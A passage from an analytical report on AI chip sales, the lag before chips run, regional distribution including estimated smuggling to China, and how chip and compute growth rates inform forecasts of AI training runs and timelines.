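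Newer disclosures show how quickly these figures go out of date. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two sites. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that this left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million H100e. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone, nearly as much as in all of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 bill. Epoch AI has not formally estimated how much compute Anthropic or OpenAI will have at the end of 2026.

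### How long chips wait before they run

The estimates for Google and Meta, like any estimate of the world's operating compute, must account for the lag between when chips are sold and when they start running. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

There is little evidence about how long the lag lasts. CoreWeave said in early 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by the end of that year it was doing so within weeks. But CoreWeave counts from when it receives the hardware, and NVIDIA may have recorded the sale earlier, when it delivered chips to a server assembler. Technical faults can also lengthen the lag. Overheating in the first racks of Blackwell chips reportedly delayed many installations for months in early 2025.

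Using a single lag for all chips also causes an error that can be large when sales are growing fast. Suppose the world's stock tripled in a year from 6.7 to 20 million H100e, and two thirds of the new chips took a full year to enter operation while the rest started at once. A uniform one-year lag would put 6.7 million H100e in operation at the end of that year, but the true number would be about 11 million.

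For forecasts of growth, the length of the lag between a chip's sale and its first use matters less than whether that lag is changing. If every chip starts running six months after it is sold, operating compute follows the same curve as sales, six months later. Sales overstate the growth of operating compute only if the lag is getting longer.

### Have companies bought more chips than they can power?

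Some critics think the wait has become very long. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) estimates that more than $200 billion worth of GPUs are sitting in warehouses. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, considers AI investment a bubble, but people with other views have described similar problems. In October 2026, TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* reported that Amazon was allegedly taking in billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA racks every month while some of its sites had no electricity for them. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that the firm has consistently seen far more GPUs leave the supply chain than data centers outside China can account for.

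The critics' strongest argument is about electricity. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so buyers acquired about 13 million H100e that year. Even if all of these were efficient Blackwells, they would need about 11 GW of IT power. If 72% of them went to the United States, those chips would need nearly 8 GW. Zitron has estimated that data centers in North America added only about 3 GW of IT load in 2025. If these figures are right, there was no power for well over half of the chips that went to the United States that year.

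An ordinary lag explains part of this gap, since it would have left 4 to 8 million H100e still waiting at the end of the year. The estimate of 3 GW also looks too low. OpenAI's capacity grew by 1.3 GW in 2025, and Epoch AI's figures imply growth of about 1.1 GW at Anthropic and 0.3 GW at xAI. If most of that growth was in North America, these three labs took up nearly all of the 3 GW. Two Meta sites, in Ohio and Texas, would have needed most of the rest, leaving almost nothing for Google, Microsoft's own products or hundreds of smaller buyers.

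In another version of the argument, which others trace to Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, the question is where six million shipped Blackwell GPUs have gone. Huang's figure of six million counted dies, and each chip has two, so the actual number of chips was three million. These need about 6 GW of power, rather than the 12 or 13 GW that six million chips would need.

Zitron's $200 billion is between 2.5 and 3 times NVIDIA's quarterly compute revenue, which was $60 billion in the quarter to April 2026 and probably $86 billion to $90 billion in the quarter to October. With a lag of two quarters, Epoch AI's upper value, around $150 billion of chips would be on their way to a data center. Zitron's figure therefore implies a somewhat longer lag, but not that most chips never run.

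Epoch AI's figures for the world's total AI power can't settle the dispute, because its *AI Chip Owners* calculates power by multiplying the number of chips sold by each chip's rated draw, so a chip in a warehouse adds as much to the total as one in use. Only evidence about particular buildings is independent of sales. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate when each part of a large data center starts operating.

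The sites in a table from Epoch AI add up to about 3.8 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, between a quarter and a third of the 12 to 16 million that should have been running. Most of the rest would be in buildings Epoch AI doesn't track. By the end of May 2026, the total for the same list of sites, including several that had just opened, was about 7.3 million. Epoch AI looks for large, growing sites, so computing power worldwide won't have grown this fast. Still, about 3.5 million H100e started running at these sites alone in five months, close to the 4 million that all chipmakers sold in the last quarter of 2025. That would be very difficult if most new chips were stuck without power.

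Epoch AI also argues that companies wouldn't keep buying more chips for long if they couldn't install them, so NVIDIA's continued growth suggests that earlier chips were installed. This is weaker evidence, because buyers may hoard chips for a while to secure their supply. Rental prices don't help much either. They rose about 30% in early 2026, which shows that working GPUs were scarce, but they would also be scarce if a power shortage kept chips from being installed.

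The critics are probably right that a lot of expensive hardware is idle at any given time, and the reports about Amazon are a reason to take a two-quarter lag at least as seriously as a one-quarter lag. But the critics haven't shown that NVIDIA's sales are a poor guide to how much compute will be running a year later.

### Where the chips end up

Customs records make it possible to track chips by country rather than by company. Most shipments begin in Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's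 AI chips by number, but many are less powerful models.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by sending servers through other countries. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Mismatches like this are common in trade data, partly because an importing country may record where goods were made and an exporting country where it sent them. But Nanos and colleagues found that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much.

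Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate of the NVIDIA compute that Chinese customers have bought legally since 2022 is only 400,000 H100e. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips over the same two years. SemiAnalysis says its data show over 1.5 GW of restricted NVIDIA chips in China. That would be about 1 million H100e if all were Hoppers and 1.8 million if all were Blackwells. These chips would explain part of the gap SemiAnalysis found between shipments and data centers.

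Other chips are close to China but not yet in use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. This is generally legal, and neither customs records nor smuggling estimates include it.

NVIDIA records a sale whether or not the buyer later smuggles the chips, so smuggling doesn't change the world total. It can cause estimates to assign chips to the wrong country or owner. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips come from server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia, not from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. If so, smuggling has little effect on the estimates for the five American labs, but it could more than double the NVIDIA compute available to Chinese labs.

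## Using chip sales to forecast training compute and AI timelines

For a forecast, the growth rate of chip sales matters more than the current count, because an error in the growth rate compounds. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a 7% error in today's count, the size of the gap between Epoch AI's model and Huang's figures, changes the forecast date for reaching any given total by only about a month. But if a forecaster assumes 3.3-fold growth when the true rate is 2.5-fold, the forecast will be four times too high after five years.

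### How fast sales are growing

Growth in the compute sold each year is the product of two other growth rates:

growth in compute sold = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Josh You of Epoch AI puts the growth of hyperscalers' capital spending at about 70% a year, and says AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year:

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

The compute added in 2025 was actually about 2.7 times the compute added in 2024. With spending up 70%, compute per dollar must have risen by nearly 60%, unless chips also made up a larger share of capital spending. Blackwell probably explains most of the increase. At Epoch AI's central prices for 2025, a dollar bought 1.7 times as much compute in B200s as in Hopper chips. The 30% figure is an average over many years, so the formula will underestimate added compute when a new chip generation takes over and overestimate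 it in between.

Epoch AI has published several growth rates that look contradictory but measure different things:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock of NVIDIA compute | 2019–2024 | 2.3× |
| Compute sold per quarter, all makers | Since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Compute sold per quarter, all makers | 2023 only | About 6× |
| Compute sold per quarter, all makers | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
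| Total stock of compute, all makers | 2025 only | About 3× |
| OpenAI's total compute | 2024 and 2025 | About 4× |
| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | About 5× |

The lowest rate, 2.3, comes from an older Epoch AI series that covers only NVIDIA and includes chips from earlier generations. At the end of 2023, Ampere chips, the generation before Hopper, still provided 62% of the computing power in that series, so the surge in H100 sales took a while to show up in the total.

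Epoch AI got the 3.3 figure by fitting a trend to quarterly sales, although it described the result as growth in total available capacity. Sales and total capacity grow at the same rate only after sales have grown steadily for years, and sales had not done so. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 90,000 H100e sold in the last quarter of 2022 and 530,000 a year later, and any trend line that starts in 2022 includes this jump. H100s and H200s provided 36% of the compute sold in the earlier quarter and 79% in the later one.

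The 2.5 figure, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* published on 29 October 2026, measures growth only after the jump. At that rate, quarterly sales double every nine months rather than every seven. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Its data end in July, before NVIDIA recorded any sales of Rubin. NVIDIA's large Rubin sales in the next quarter make that explanation more plausible.

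For a forecast that starts today, 2.5-fold a year is the best of these rates. The tripling of the total stock in 2025 should not be extrapolated, because the stock's growth would slow even if sales kept growing at the same rate. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will rise from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 49 million at the end of 2026, about a 2.5-fold increase.

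### Why training compute has grown faster than sales

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. Over five years, that rate multiplies training compute by about 3,100, while 2.3-fold annual growth in NVIDIA's installed base multiplies the base by 64. Using the installed base as a direct proxy would have underestimated the growth in training compute by a factor of nearly 50.

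Longer training runs explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that runs get about 1.4 times longer each year, while training compute grows 4.8-fold. The remaining growth, about 3.4-fold a year, comes from using more computing power at once. Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely, which would end the growth from longer runs.

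AI companies have also acquired a larger share of the world's chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that industry's share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% to 80%, while the share held by governments and universities fell. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold annual increase that outpaces the growth in chip sales.

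The evidence that the labs' own share is growing is weaker. OpenAI's compute grew more than fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, which raised OpenAI's share of all compute sold from just under 6% to just under 9%. But in 2024 the world's stock grew roughly fourfold, and OpenAI gained little or no share. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100e sold by the end of 2023 and about 6.7 million a year later. The 2023 total is somewhat too low because it leaves out chips sold before 2022, but growth was still roughly fourfold. There is also too little evidence, You warns, to draw stable trend lines.

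The fivefold trend in training compute is becoming outdated. To stay on trend, a model would have needed about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times as much as Grok 4, but Epoch AI's list includes no model close to that. Labs may have trained such models without publishing how much compute they used, or the trend may have slowed.

### How much of the world's compute can the labs take?

Based on Epoch AI's September estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025 if the deployment lag was one quarter, or 24% if it was two. The five largest labs together had 38% with a one-quarter lag, or 51% with a two-quarter lag.

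In an illustration, You supposes that two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world's total triples:

share after *t* years = 20% × (lab growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ

The table repeats his calculation with the newer growth rate of 2.5.

| Years from start | World grows 3× a year | World grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
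| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | Over 100% |

Neither column is a forecast. The right-hand column becomes impossible in the fourth year, so before then the labs' growth would have to slow or chip production would have to speed up. Small changes in the assumed rates also move that date a lot.

Until now, a lab could increase its compute faster than the world total grew, because it could rent chips that someone else would have used. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, for example, added no chips to the world total. Once the labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total does. Chip sales would then track the labs' growth much better than they have so far.

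Quadrupling compute every year would then require spending to roughly triple annually, with chips 30% more cost-effective each year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). AI capital spending is already nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and two years of tripling would take it to nearly 10%. In You's view, this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. He doesn't expect progress to stop, since even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

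In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute would normally grow faster than spending, because chips become cheaper per operation. But rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, which would cancel out a typical year's fall in cost per operation for a lab paying the new prices.

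### From a lab's chips to a training run

Even a perfect count of a lab's chips would leave the size of its training runs uncertain. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. At OpenAI, the share for R&D fell to about half in 2025. A shift like this slows the growth of training compute. If a lab's total compute quadrupled while the R&D share fell from two thirds to a half, R&D compute would only triple.

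Experiments take most of the research compute, at least at OpenAI in 2024, and many never produce a released model. Labs can therefore make their largest training run bigger without more chips by running fewer or smaller experiments. But they can't do this indefinitely, and experiments are how researchers find better algorithms.

User demand, by contrast, pulls chips from training to inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them grows 3.4-fold. The demand figures are rough, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are. If the figures are even approximately right, labs have a strong commercial reason to make this shift.

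H100e are also a poor measure of inference capacity. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the chips can calculate. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its stored record of the conversation from memory, so the speed of this step usually depends on how fast they can read memory. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second if prompts were 8,000 tokens long. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of some AI agents, the same chips could produce only 500 million.

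Newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in raw speed. By Li's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for this, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The size of the difference depends on the model and prompts assumed. In May, Epoch AI calculated growth of 3.4-fold for both short and long prompts. Still, H100e figures probably understate how fast the industry's ability to run AI agents is growing. This doesn't mean that training compute is growing faster too, because training depends more on raw speed.

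### What forecasters have done with chip data

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cited the jump in NVIDIA's data center revenue as evidence of an investment boom. He assumed that training compute would keep growing by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year and that better algorithms would contribute about as much again. From this he concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also expected the largest cluster to reach the equivalent of about a million H100s around 2026. Colossus 2 had roughly 1.1 million by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, so his hardware forecast was very close. His 2027 date could still be wrong, because it also depends on how much the extra compute improves AI's capabilities.

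Also in 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* based its forecast on factory output rather than revenue. It projected that the number of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its median projection, there would be enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, as it was at the time, a 2030 training run would use only 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one lab could get at most a fifth of the world's chips, that run would require a global supply of about 100 million H100 equivalents.

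Sales have run well ahead of that requirement. If they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world total will pass 100 million H100e in late 2027, more than two years early. Epoch AI was also right about what would limit production. Its *Data Insights* found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor dies, were the bottlenecks in 2025. The 2024 forecast's assumption that about 80% of a lab's compute could go to training new models looks too optimistic, since OpenAI used only about half of its compute for all research and development in 2025.

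*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research, based the size of its training runs on a separate forecast of chip production, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Sales since then have been slightly ahead of his forecast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on Dean's work to project each region's share of compute to 2031.

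AI Futures Project has revised its timelines by much more than its compute forecast was off. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Chip sales can hardly explain the change, since sales growth did not speed up in that period.

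These newer models use compute less directly than a simple trend line would. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the approach back to a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much training compute human-level AI would need and predicted a median date of 2050. Cotra combined chips and algorithms into "effective compute". If a lab's training compute triples and better algorithms make each operation twice as useful, effective compute grows sixfold. Later models added AI's own contribution to research, which depends on compute for experiments as well as for training. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder partly from AI companies' revenue and partly from how much AI already speeds up their work. Forecasters can use chip data to help estimate how quickly labs approach that threshold, but not to determine the threshold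 itself.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will take about 3.3 years to rise from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁹ FLOP. If growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, it will take about 5.8 years, a delay of 2.5 years. The delay for a given capability could be shorter if better algorithms made up the difference, or longer if a lack of compute for experiments slowed algorithmic progress too.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that longer lead times could slow compute growth even without a shortage of money. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but a large data center takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to these delays. It also assumed that investors would wait for returns from one expansion before funding the next.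 OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or about 2035 after allowing for the delays.

No such slowdown has appeared so far. OpenAI's spending on cloud compute grew 2.4-fold in 2025 and should roughly triple in 2026. The argument for a delay assumed that investors would wait for returns before committing more money, but they have committed it long before seeing them. OpenAI's spending is still well below the roughly $300 billion of investment at which Epoch AI expected new factories to become the constraint, so this part of the argument remains untested.

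### Can sales keep growing this fast?

The best reason to expect continued growth is that the labs' customers are paying for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Hyperscalers are also still increasing their budgets. Bogaart and colleagues report spending of $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and project $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Huang expects NVIDIA to take in over $1 trillion between 2025 and 2027 (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Sees Compute Revenue Exploding to $1 Trillion in Just Two Years*). He has an obvious interest in that forecast, but NVIDIA's data center revenue is already running at about $430 billion a year.

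Some market analysts expect much slower growth. S&P Global (2026) projects that AI infrastructure revenue will rise from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030, or 28% a year. With chips improving 30% a year, compute sold would grow only about 1.7-fold annually. This forecast already looks low. At a steady 28% a year, the whole market would reach about $430 billion in 2026, and NVIDIA's data center business alone now matches that figure. Growth could still slow sharply later in the decade.

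A shortage of electrical power could cause such a slowdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system would need 9 GW by 2030 if trends continued, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Companies can reduce the power needed at any one site by splitting a training run between sites, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that new gas plants would add only about 20% to the cost of the hardware. But new transmission lines typically take about ten years, and companies can't speed that up much by paying more.

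Capital is the other likely limit. Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and The Information argues that money, not chips, is becoming the main bottleneck. Capital spending already takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so further growth increasingly depends on borrowing.

Anthropic's borrowing shows that lenders are willing to finance AI compute, but also why some people distrust the revenue from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which sells the chips, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google guarantees part of the rent on data centers built for Anthropic, and the builders borrowed another $15.2 billion. NVIDIA has also invested in companies that buy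 its chips, including CoreWeave. When a seller helps finance its customers, its sales can grow faster than the customers could otherwise afford.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. Lenders provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Some of this difference reflects the order in which lenders get repaid, so the guarantee is worth less than 2.75 percentage points. Lenders evidently thought Anthropic could pay, and its revenue has since grown greatly. But only 13% of the debt was unguaranteed, so the deal is weak evidence of how much they would have lent without Broadcom.

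Supplier financing makes it riskier to extrapolate from past chip counts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong, since the chips exist whoever guaranteed the loan. If AI revenue disappointed, the labs would order fewer chips just as their suppliers had to cover the labs' debts, leaving the suppliers with less money to support new sales. Chip sales could then fall quickly, and a forecast that assumed a steady growth rate of 2.5 would miss the drop.
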